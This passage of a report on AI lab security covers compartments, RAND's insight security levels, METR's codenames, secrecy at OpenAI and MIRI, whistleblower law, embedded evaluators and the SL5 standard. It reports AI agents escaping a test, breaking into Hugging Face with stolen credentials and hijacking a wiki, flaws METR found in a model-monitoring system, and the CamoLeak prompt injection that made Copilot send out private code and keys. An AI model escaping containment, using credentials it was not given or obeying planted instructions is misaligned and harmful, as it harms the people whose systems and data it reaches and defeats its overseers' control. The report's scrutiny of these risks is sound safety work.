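Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for algorithmic insights. Compartments limit what a single theft reveals and reduce the number of people who know everything. A company might separate its network designs from its data processing, or general methods from those that enable a dangerous ability.

They illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team has a secret recipe that greatly reduces the cost of training, and Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. At ISL1, the lowest level, there are no compartments, so she reads the recipe.

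| Level | How the organisation separates the teams | How Chen gets her answer | What a thief who controls her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it | The other team's leader gives her a summary | Her team's work and the summary |
| ISL3 | Written access lists, codewords, separate confidentiality agreements and automatic access controls | An approved summary, without the techniques or settings, through a logged channel | The same, but unusual requests to other teams raise an alarm |
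| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, and software that tracks copies of secret files | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, with no way to decrypt the other team's files |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Staff carry the summary between buildings under a two-person rule | The same, with no digital route to the other team |

Chen would first notice formal restrictions on an ordinary question at ISL3. The hidden mark at ISL4 helps investigators trace a leaked document to its recipient, but it doesn't help if she explains the idea to a friend. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this especially hard for AI research, which often depends on combining results from different areas.

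The example is easier than many real cases because Chen knows what to ask. If the other team discovered that its recipe made half of her data unnecessary, nothing in the procedure would ensure that anyone told her, and she could spend months preparing data that the company no longer needed. As a partial remedy, Compton proposed in December 1942 to increase the number of responsible people exempt from compartment restrictions. Such people can spot connections between teams, but each is also far more useful to a spy than an ordinary member of one compartment.

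### METR's system

A small organisation can adopt much of this without separate buildings. In February 2026, the independent evaluator METR described its own system, which sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. METR puts the level at the front of document titles and channel names so that staff don't have to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless somebody has marked it for sharing.

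The strictest level covers unreleased models that companies let METR test. When METR gets access to one, it generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can send the model questions and read its answers. They also make a private copy of METR's testing and analysis code, parts of which are normally public, because a change to the shared code could show colleagues that a test was under way.

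Researchers use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it means, and they call its maker the "playful-panda lab". This makes the codename a habit, so they are less likely to say the real name when somebody else can hear.

METR also warns staff about less obvious ways to leak information. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside the room. An employee who denies having access to one model, but later refuses to answer the same question about another, hints that they have access to the second. A bet on a public prediction market can also reveal what somebody knows. Staff may use only public information when commenting on AI companies. They should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a certain ability, because listeners may assume the claims are based on secret tests.

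New employees at METR practise handling awkward questions in one-to-one role-plays with a colleague. METR gives them standard replies, praises people who handle secrets carefully and asks staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. It keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong. The log is useful only if people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. An empty log is more likely to mean that people aren't reporting mistakes than that they aren't making any.

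METR has not said how many slips it records or how much time the system takes. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date but doesn't test whether they work over time. METR's secrets suit codenames unusually well because many are simple facts about which company supplied a model and when. A codename does less to protect a training technique, which engineers have to understand to use it.

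### Access rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began tightening its internal security in 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Under a system known as "tenting", only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or talk about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of the reasoning model o1, codenamed "Strawberry", which employees could discuss only with others who had access.

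One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Work across teams became harder and development slowed. OpenAI later began giving more people access to the particular projects they needed. These accounts come from unnamed people, and nobody has published a measure of the delay.

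OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider investment in security and not a response to one incident. It had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tents don't prevent distillation, because a rival can collect the answers from the public product. They are meant to protect secrets that outsiders can't see, and even that protection seems to have been incomplete. In the summer of 2026, Hacktron's researchers reportedly read files in OpenAI's main code repository through staff accounts. Either those employees had unusually wide access or much of the code was outside the tents.

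Anthropic has used compartments since at least 2023, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed them in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The company limited how many people knew about each technique that made training more efficient. Very few employees could therefore leak all the techniques, though a fairly large number could leak one.

### Secrecy between colleagues at MIRI

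MIRI went further in one respect and discouraged researchers from asking what their colleagues were doing, since someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, described the rule from her time as a researcher there between 2015 and 2017. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive about their projects instead, and the executive could connect people with similar interests. Taylor said she had learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects.

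She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing her views on when advanced AI might arrive, and that the secrecy made it hard to discuss the secrecy itself. She linked this atmosphere to a serious mental health crisis, though she also described several other pressures.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, remembered the rule's origin differently. Some researchers had wanted to do closed work, and long discussions followed about whether even the list of people on a project should be secret. He recalled telling them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor remembered hearing the rule announced at a meeting and objecting to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

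Other people replied that such rules are normal in government and military work, where staff may not be allowed to discuss a project with members of their own small group or even admit that it exists. Some researchers may also find it easier to say nothing than to decide each time what they can say. But a cleared employee normally has written rules and a security officer to consult, while an employee who depends on one executive for both permission and contacts has nobody else to ask if that executive is busy or mistaken.

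Taylor suggested letting people say they were working on something secret without saying what it was. This would have protected the research almost as well, since knowing who is on secret projects in a small office reveals little about the ideas. It would be riskier if a project had just taken on the organisation's only specialist in a particular method. Even then, the organisation could hide that one person's involvement and let everyone else talk normally.

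### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of everyone else. Each then has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping it, so the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% |
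| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Telling 50 people instead of 1,000 therefore reduces the yearly risk of a leak from 63 percent to 5 percent. If the company divides all 1,000 employees into 20 compartments of 50, the chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 63 percent, but a typical leak reveals only about a twentieth of the company's secrets. This benefit shrinks whenever somebody joins another compartment. If everyone belongs to two, each compartment has 100 members and a yearly risk of about 10 percent.

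The 0.1 percent rate is invented, but the Manhattan Project provides a rough comparison. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. If it had employed that many for three years, its 1,500 leak investigations would come to about 0.4 percent per person per year, and its 100 espionage cases to about 0.03 percent. Many workers knew nothing worth leaking, and an investigation doesn't prove a leak, so these figures show only that 0.1 percent is not absurd.

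The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Redundancies or a bitter argument over safety can make many employees willing to talk at once, and one stolen chat archive exposes everyone who used it. If the rate is 0.05 percent in nine years out of ten and 0.55 percent in the tenth, a year of crisis, the average is still 0.1 percent. For 1,000 people, the chance of a leak in a randomly chosen year falls to about 45 percent, but the company should expect five or six leaks in the crisis year, when it would probably be least able to deal with them.

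A short list can also make its members more attractive targets. If spies can identify the 50 people and their efforts make each one ten times as likely to leak, the yearly risk rises from 5 percent to 39 percent. That is still lower than the risk with 1,000 people at the original rate, but the benefit of the short list is much smaller than it would be without this targeting. The list therefore needs protection, and the people on it need more help than other staff in recognising and reporting approaches from spies.

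### AI assistants that can read everything

A company can undo its compartments by giving one AI assistant access to all of them. Many assistants search internal documents before they answer. If the assistant searches with its own account, which can open every file, an employee who asks about a restricted training run can receive an answer from a document they are not allowed to read, even if no one intends a leak.

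The company can fix this by making the assistant search with the permissions of whoever is asking. But if the company has trained the assistant on restricted code, the secrets may be in the model's weights, which have no separate access list for each fact. The assistant might then complete an engineer's line of code with a setting from another team's secret recipe. The safest solution is to leave restricted material out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment.

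Correct permissions don't stop every attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw that a security researcher demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant in 2025. The attacker hid instructions in text the assistant would read while helping a developer, and the assistant then sent out code and access keys from private repositories the developer was entitled to open. To prevent such attacks, a company also has to restrict where its assistants can send data. Starting at ISL2, RAND's framework has organisations control the use of insights as training data, and at ISL4 it rules out coding assistants that run on anyone else's computers.

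An organisation can check whether the assistant leaks information between compartments by putting a distinctive false fact in each one and asking about it from an account that lacks access. If the answer contains the false fact, information is leaking from that compartment. The test should cover automatic meeting summaries and any memory the assistant keeps between tasks, because an agent that works for two teams can carry information from one to the other.

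An assistant with access to everything could notice when two teams were solving the same problem, but its account would also be the most valuable one in the company to steal. A research manager who compares brief project descriptions each month can find much of the same duplication at less risk.

### Signs that compartments are failing

Compartments can fail by letting secrets out or by blocking useful information. Security staff tend to notice leaks, but nobody is responsible by default for noticing when useful information isn't shared. The signs below cover both problems.

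| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams finish the same work | Nobody can see both projects | A manager who compares short project descriptions |
| Serious errors appear only when teams combine their work | Reviewers see one part at a time | At least one reviewer with access to both parts |
| Staff often leave secrets unlocked or discuss them in private chats | The rules are too inconvenient, or people don't understand them | Ask why before adding penalties |
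| Access lists only get longer | Nobody removes people who change jobs | Access that expires unless a manager renews it |
| Requests for access wait for weeks | Too few people can approve them | A deadline and a deputy |
| A team cites secrecy whenever others criticise it | It is using compartments to avoid scrutiny | A trusted reviewer from another team |

Even at Los Alamos, where the scientists knew what was at stake, night patrols collected about 30 unlocked documents a week. An organisation that finds none should check that it is searching for them. Secrecy can also serve as an excuse. British officials who came to the United States in late 1942 to discuss sharing atomic research found that the Americans used compartments as a convenient reason to withhold information from them.

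Staff need a way to share safety problems across internal boundaries, as the uranium stores in Tennessee showed. In an AI company, one team might know that a training method makes models more likely to deceive users, while another team tests the finished model without knowing that the method was used. The first team can warn the testers about the behaviour without giving them the details of the method, but only if it knows who they are.

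## Keeping outside scrutiny possible

A company that hides its work from spies also hides it from people who could find its mistakes. Outsiders need evidence to check a claim that a model is safe, and the best evidence, such as training records and failed tests, is often what the company most wants to protect. Each reviewer who sees it could also leak it.

### Kantrowitz's case against lasting secrecy

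In *The Weapon of Openness*, a 1989 essay about military technology, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy strengthens a country briefly and then weakens it. He wrote that people can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone powerful, but that some errors are "cherished" because powerful people have staked their prestige or budgets on them. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. A scientist who spots one in a secret project can't call on outside experts, so the side with more political strength tends to win the argument.

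Kantrowitz thought secrecy also encouraged corruption, since officials who waste money or favour their friends are less likely to have to explain themselves. These habits then spread to the organisation's next secret project.

Kantrowitz gave two reasons why wartime projects such as the Manhattan Project succeeded despite their secrecy. The scientists brought the habits of open research with them, and the emergency discouraged people from using secrecy to advance their careers. He was convinced that things would have gone very differently if the United States had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system. If he was right, early success is a poor guide to the long-term effects of secrecy, because the benefits appear quickly while the harms build up where outsiders can't see them.

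Kantrowitz also used the NSA's case against open cryptography to challenge the agency itself. Bobby Inman had warned that a few academic mathematicians could show other countries that their codes were insecure. Inman was assuming that those countries' secret experts would miss what a small open group would find, and Kantrowitz asked whether America's secret experts would miss such things too. GCHQ's record supports both sides, since its mathematicians discovered public-key encryption first but the agency made little use of it.

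The essay gives few examples, and critics have offered counterexamples. The NSA and the large defence contractors have done secret work for decades without an obvious decline. Private companies also develop many products in secret. Another objection is that an organisation can disclose information selectively, first to people who will use it well and later to everyone. Publicity can also give enemies ideas. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed the potential of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

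American stealth aircraft have a similarly mixed record. The air force flew the F-117 in 1981, kept it secret until 1988 and used it successfully in the 1991 Gulf War. The navy's A-12 was also secret, and its managers passed on optimistic forecasts while its weight and cost grew. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress he planned to buy 620 of them. He cancelled it nine months later, before one had flown. Open programmes overrun as well, so neither case shows that secrecy does more harm over time, the central part of Kantrowitz's claim.

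In an AI company, the argument is stronger for some secrets than for others. If a secret training method is poor, the resulting model does worse than its rivals and customers leave. But customers can't see managers ignoring warnings about a model the company uses only internally, so the market does little to correct that kind of error.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate for six days, and critics complained that the two groups had too little time and access.

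On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published a four-page letter and gave their own accounts on social media. The table draws on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

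| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the investigation and on keeping models easy to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
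| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

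In an internal memo, the company wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving the ability to monitor advanced models.

More details came out later, mostly from unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company suspected a leak of model designs, which the researchers deny, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*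 (2026).

Disappearing messages are a sensible defence against someone who steals a phone. They also destroy the record of what an employee shared, which makes it harder to catch a leaker and harder for an honest employee to prove their innocence.

Nobody has published the messages, the rule that the researchers allegedly broke or a list of what outsiders received, and METR declined to comment. OpenAI could name the rule even if it can't describe a leaked secret without repeating it. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were dismissed for an ordinary breach of confidentiality or for talking to auditors. The three say that remaining staff are now afraid to speak up. Staff could be afraid even if the dismissals were justified, because they don't know which conduct to avoid.

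OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had complained to the board about weak security. He said the company's stated reason was that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI said that his complaints had not led to his departure.

### Where an employee can take a concern

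American law gives employees in classified work and in AI companies different people to turn to.

| | Classified work | AI companies in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hear the secret | Managers, inspectors general, Congress's intelligence committees | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
| What a protected report can cover | Lawbreaking, serious waste, abuse of authority, danger to the public | Lawbreaking, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
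| Telling a journalist | Unprotected if the information is classified | Generally unprotected |
| Outside reviewers | Auditors and advisers with clearances | Mostly evaluators whom the company invites |

An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back because Justice Department lawyers said it did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after the dispute became public. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025.

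Legislators who are briefed on a secret programme can't always evaluate it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer.

Protection from retaliation is also limited. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies to punish whistleblowers by withdrawing their clearances, but courts have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped Pentagon investigators examine Trailblazer, a failed surveillance project that cost more than $1 billion. He later spoke to a journalist, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor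 computer offence.

The most specific protection for whistleblowers in AI companies comes from SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem by chance may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports.

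New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours but has no whistleblower section. Whistleblowers there depend instead on general labour law, which also covers many contractors. Under both states' laws, officials depend on the company to recognise and report an incident, unless an employee tells them first.

None of this would clearly protect someone who takes a concern to METR. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private outsiders or the press. He thought this was probably right, although it didn't settle whether OpenAI had acted fairly. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive also protects some people who go public, for example when authorities have failed to act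 on an earlier report.

Company policies fill some of the gap. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024. The next month it dropped exit agreements that had threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a whistleblower support group, called it the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies. The assessment came eight months before the dismissals and covered the policy's text, not how the company would apply it. OpenAI's security team is one of several that handle reports of violations, so an employee with a complaint about security staff needs a route that avoids them.

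### Terms of access for outside evaluators

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model could also do harm inside the company long before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

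OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models) and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

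| Term | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Main question | Do OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation? | Do models try to subvert controls, and would anyone notice? |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
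| Limit on publication | No results about internal-only models | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

The right to disclose limits takes away almost none of OpenAI's secrecy, and it helps readers judge how far to trust a conclusion. SB 53 has a similar rule for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Developers may remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

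Transluce's publication limit is more serious, since Apollo's main argument for working inside companies is that danger may arise in models the public never sees. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to that committee. If Transluce finds something alarming about an internal model, the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

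Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

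By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what their agreement covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent a definitive finding. An agreement that listed the models and stages of training by name would have made the dispute less likely. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) suggests building assessments around specific safety claims, which also helps both sides work out what evidence the evaluator needs.

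An older British arrangement shows that reviewers can publish a damaging conclusion without revealing the secret material they examined. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury examined the source code of telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei owned the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British security officials oversaw it. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security, partly because reviewers couldn't confirm that the code they had read matched the software in use.

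In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its models. METR found vulnerabilities in the older version it examined. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the live system, but METR had not evaluated that claim. Evaluators should therefore have the right to return and test repairs.

For everyday contact with evaluators, an organisation can set simpler rules. Suppose an evaluator asks for records of a model evading a monitor, along with the monitor's code. A named employee checks the request against a written list of what staff may share. A colleague removes any details of the training method from the records, and the employee then sends them through an approved channel that keeps a copy. The evaluator reads the code on site, on a company computer with no internet connection, much as experts in American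 patent cases read a rival's source code. After an agreed period for fixes, the evaluator may publish the findings and say what the company removed.

If security staff later question the exchange, the log will show who approved it. The organisation should still give a written reason before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator, and let a board committee review the decision. Such a process would have answered many of the remaining questions about OpenAI's dismissals.

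### Hidden dangers and helpful leaks

Some researchers think tight secrecy inside an AI company could itself be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that developing very powerful AI in secret would leave too few experts looking for signs that it was out of control, and would give a handful of leaders power that nobody else could check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power, or build into it a hidden loyalty to themselves that colleagues would not discover.

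There is better evidence that AI companies conceal their systems' misbehaviour than that their leaders secretly plot to misuse them. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. The case shows that outsiders can't rely on a company to volunteer such incidents, though it doesn't show that the delay caused further harm. No public case shows a company's leaders using secret AI to seize power. The argument that they might rests on what future systems could do, and on the fact that a private company can adopt a government's secrecy compartments without its checks, such as elections, courts and inspectors general.

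The argument against leaking is that it helps rivals, including those with worse intentions. On 1 September The Information reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The three dismissed employees deny being the source. From such a report, the public can learn of a safety problem, but competitors can also learn which technique to look for. A leaker makes that trade-off alone, usually without knowing what rivals already have.

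Formal access for evaluators carries less risk, and a company can estimate how much. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret in a year, adding six evaluators to the 50 employees who know it raises the yearly risk of a leak from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. For a technique worth $110 million to a rival, the extra expected loss is about $0.6 million. If the evaluators are ten times as likely to leak as employees, perhaps because their own computers are poorly protected, the risk rises to 10.4 percent and the extra expected loss to about $6 million. The company can avoid much of this added risk by providing secure computers on site, as OpenAI has agreed to do for Transluce.

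Evaluators also don't need every secret. A transcript of an agent breaking into a website seldom reveals how its developers trained it. Evidence about how quickly a company's research is advancing is more likely to expose secrets, as METR found when Anthropic removed the most informative material from its assessment. In those cases an independent body, such as a board committee with its own technical advisers, should see the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports the published conclusion.

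To catch misuse by insiders, a company can record who uses its most capable models without the usual safeguards and what they ask for, and let a reviewer who doesn't report to those people read the records. Without learning how the company trains its models, the reviewer can look for signs that someone is secretly altering a model's loyalties or planning an attack.

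## Choosing an overall level of security and checking that it holds

An organisation's rules on hiring, remote work, access and outside review have to fit together, because a thief will use whichever route is weakest. Soundproofing a meeting room achieves little if the minutes go to a chat channel that 1,000 people can read. RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) help because each combines technical, physical and personnel measures against one class of attacker.

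The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at ISL4 also needs everything in the three levels below. It can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that protects its weights at ISL4 but its insights only at ISL2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Protecting insights at a higher level than weights would make little sense, because anyone who steals the weights also learns some of the insights.

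### What each level costs

Most organisations could reach ISL2 quickly and cheaply. ISL1 consists mainly of ordinary precautions, such as a second login step and software that detects intruders. ISL2 applies these precautions everywhere, with no forgotten laptops or old accounts.

Researchers would start to notice the restrictions at ISL3. They would have to wait for a security review before using a new open-source library, and browse the web in a separate browser profile or on another device. Software could stop them from copying text out of a research document, and administrators' special access would expire after a set time. Security staff would randomly check desks and computers, while monitoring software looked for warning signs such as a sudden rise in downloads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could do all this within a recognisable corporate structure, since security-conscious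 defence contractors already work in a similar way.

Under ISL4, staff leave their phones outside secure areas, which have no Wi-Fi, and may have their bags searched on the way out. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Employees with the most powerful accounts must take holidays and rotate jobs, so that whoever replaces them has a chance to notice misuse. The ban on outside coding assistants could greatly slow a small group's programming, but it matters less to a frontier lab, which can use its own model.

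At ISL5, security takes priority over keeping the work going. If a secret training run fails at 3 a.m., the engineer on call has to travel to the secure site, because the rules make no exceptions for emergencies.

| Level | Effect on daily work | What has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Hardly any | Nothing |
| ISL2 | Some training, and fewer widely shared documents | Nothing |
| ISL3 | Waits for approval, less convenient computers, visible monitoring | Staff screening and monitoring, checks on suppliers |
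| ISL4 | Fixed workplaces, searches, restricted travel, duty to report some relationships | Shielded and soundproof rooms, perimeter sensors, verified hardware |
| ISL5 | All sensitive work on site, and one top compartment per person | Government-standard buildings, cleared staff, separate suppliers for different compartments |

Separate suppliers matter because a state might have tampered with one manufacturer's equipment but not another's. Finding separate suppliers takes time, and a hardened building can take years to construct and accredit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise organisations that might need ISL3 or higher within several years to start preparing their buildings, staff checks and supply chains now.

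### The dispute over expensive measures

RAND's experts largely agreed about the basic measures in ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, they disagreed about soundproofed and shielded rooms, which most intelligence veterans wanted but some cybersecurity specialists were doubtful about.

They had a similar argument about measures that slow research. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and the disruption large, but they disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets justified the measures. Professional experience probably explains part of the disagreement, because a security engineer mostly deals with attackers who work over the internet, while an intelligence officer knows of operations that involved microphones and break-ins.

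If the prosecution is right that an employee planted the recorder at OpenAI, shielded walls would not have stopped him, but a locked room, a ban on personal electronics or a regular search might have. The evidence for shielding comes mainly from espionage outside AI, so an organisation on a limited budget should start with locks and searches.

A company can apply the argument about speed using its own figures. Suppose it leads its closest rival by four months, and new restrictions slow all its research by 10 percent. Over a year, it would lose 1.2 months of progress. If a thief took all its methods, the company would lose its whole lead. The restrictions therefore protect its lead only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 30 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 4).

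Few measures could achieve that across a whole company. But if the company can confine both its most valuable methods and the restrictions to a group that does a tenth of the research, the delay falls to about 0.12 months and a reduction of three points is enough. This favours strict rules for a few people over moderately strict rules for everyone. The calculation leaves out harm to the public, which could justify a much larger delay.

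### A standard for the top level

No company can buy RAND's top level of security, SL5, as a finished product. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working out how to build it, with help from security staff at AI companies, data-centre operators and government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the first draft of its standard. It is meant to make frontier labs able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, whose models would be especially attractive to steal or sabotage.

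Under the draft, the company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that run only tested and digitally signed code. Researchers can't open an interactive coding session inside an enclave. They and any AI models that design experiments run untested code on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

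Each enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which can protect model weights very well. Over a link that carries one million bits per second, a thief who defeated every other protection would still need about 185 days to copy a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits). The same link could carry roughly 20,000 words of text each second, enough for a great deal of legitimate work. However, the limit can do almost nothing to protect insights, because a ten-kilobyte description of a training method could leave in less than a tenth of a second.

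The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They normally have no windows, and visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must always be present. Metal enclosures around the enclave's computers reduce the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within five if staff leave sensitive material outside locked containers.

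The company vets its own staff in five tiers, using a questionnaire modelled on the government's Standard Form 86. It repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the best approximation a private employer can manage, but leave open whether it would be good enough.

The draft covers slow items first because a company can't add them at short notice. A company can change its password rules in an afternoon, but chip designers have to include security features before a chip goes into production. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some protections, and that the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Likewise, if a building took two and a half years to design, construct and approve, a company that wanted it by the end of 2029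 would have to begin by the middle of 2027.

Some of the design may prove impractical. Companies now spread large training runs over several data centres, and the contributors aren't sure that any long-distance link can resist a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. Without such links, staff would have to carry encrypted disks between sites, which could rule out training across several sites. There is also no reliable way to detect poisoned training data. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the contributors, although according to the draft's acknowledgements this doesn't imply endorsement.

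### What the companies promise and what they have reached

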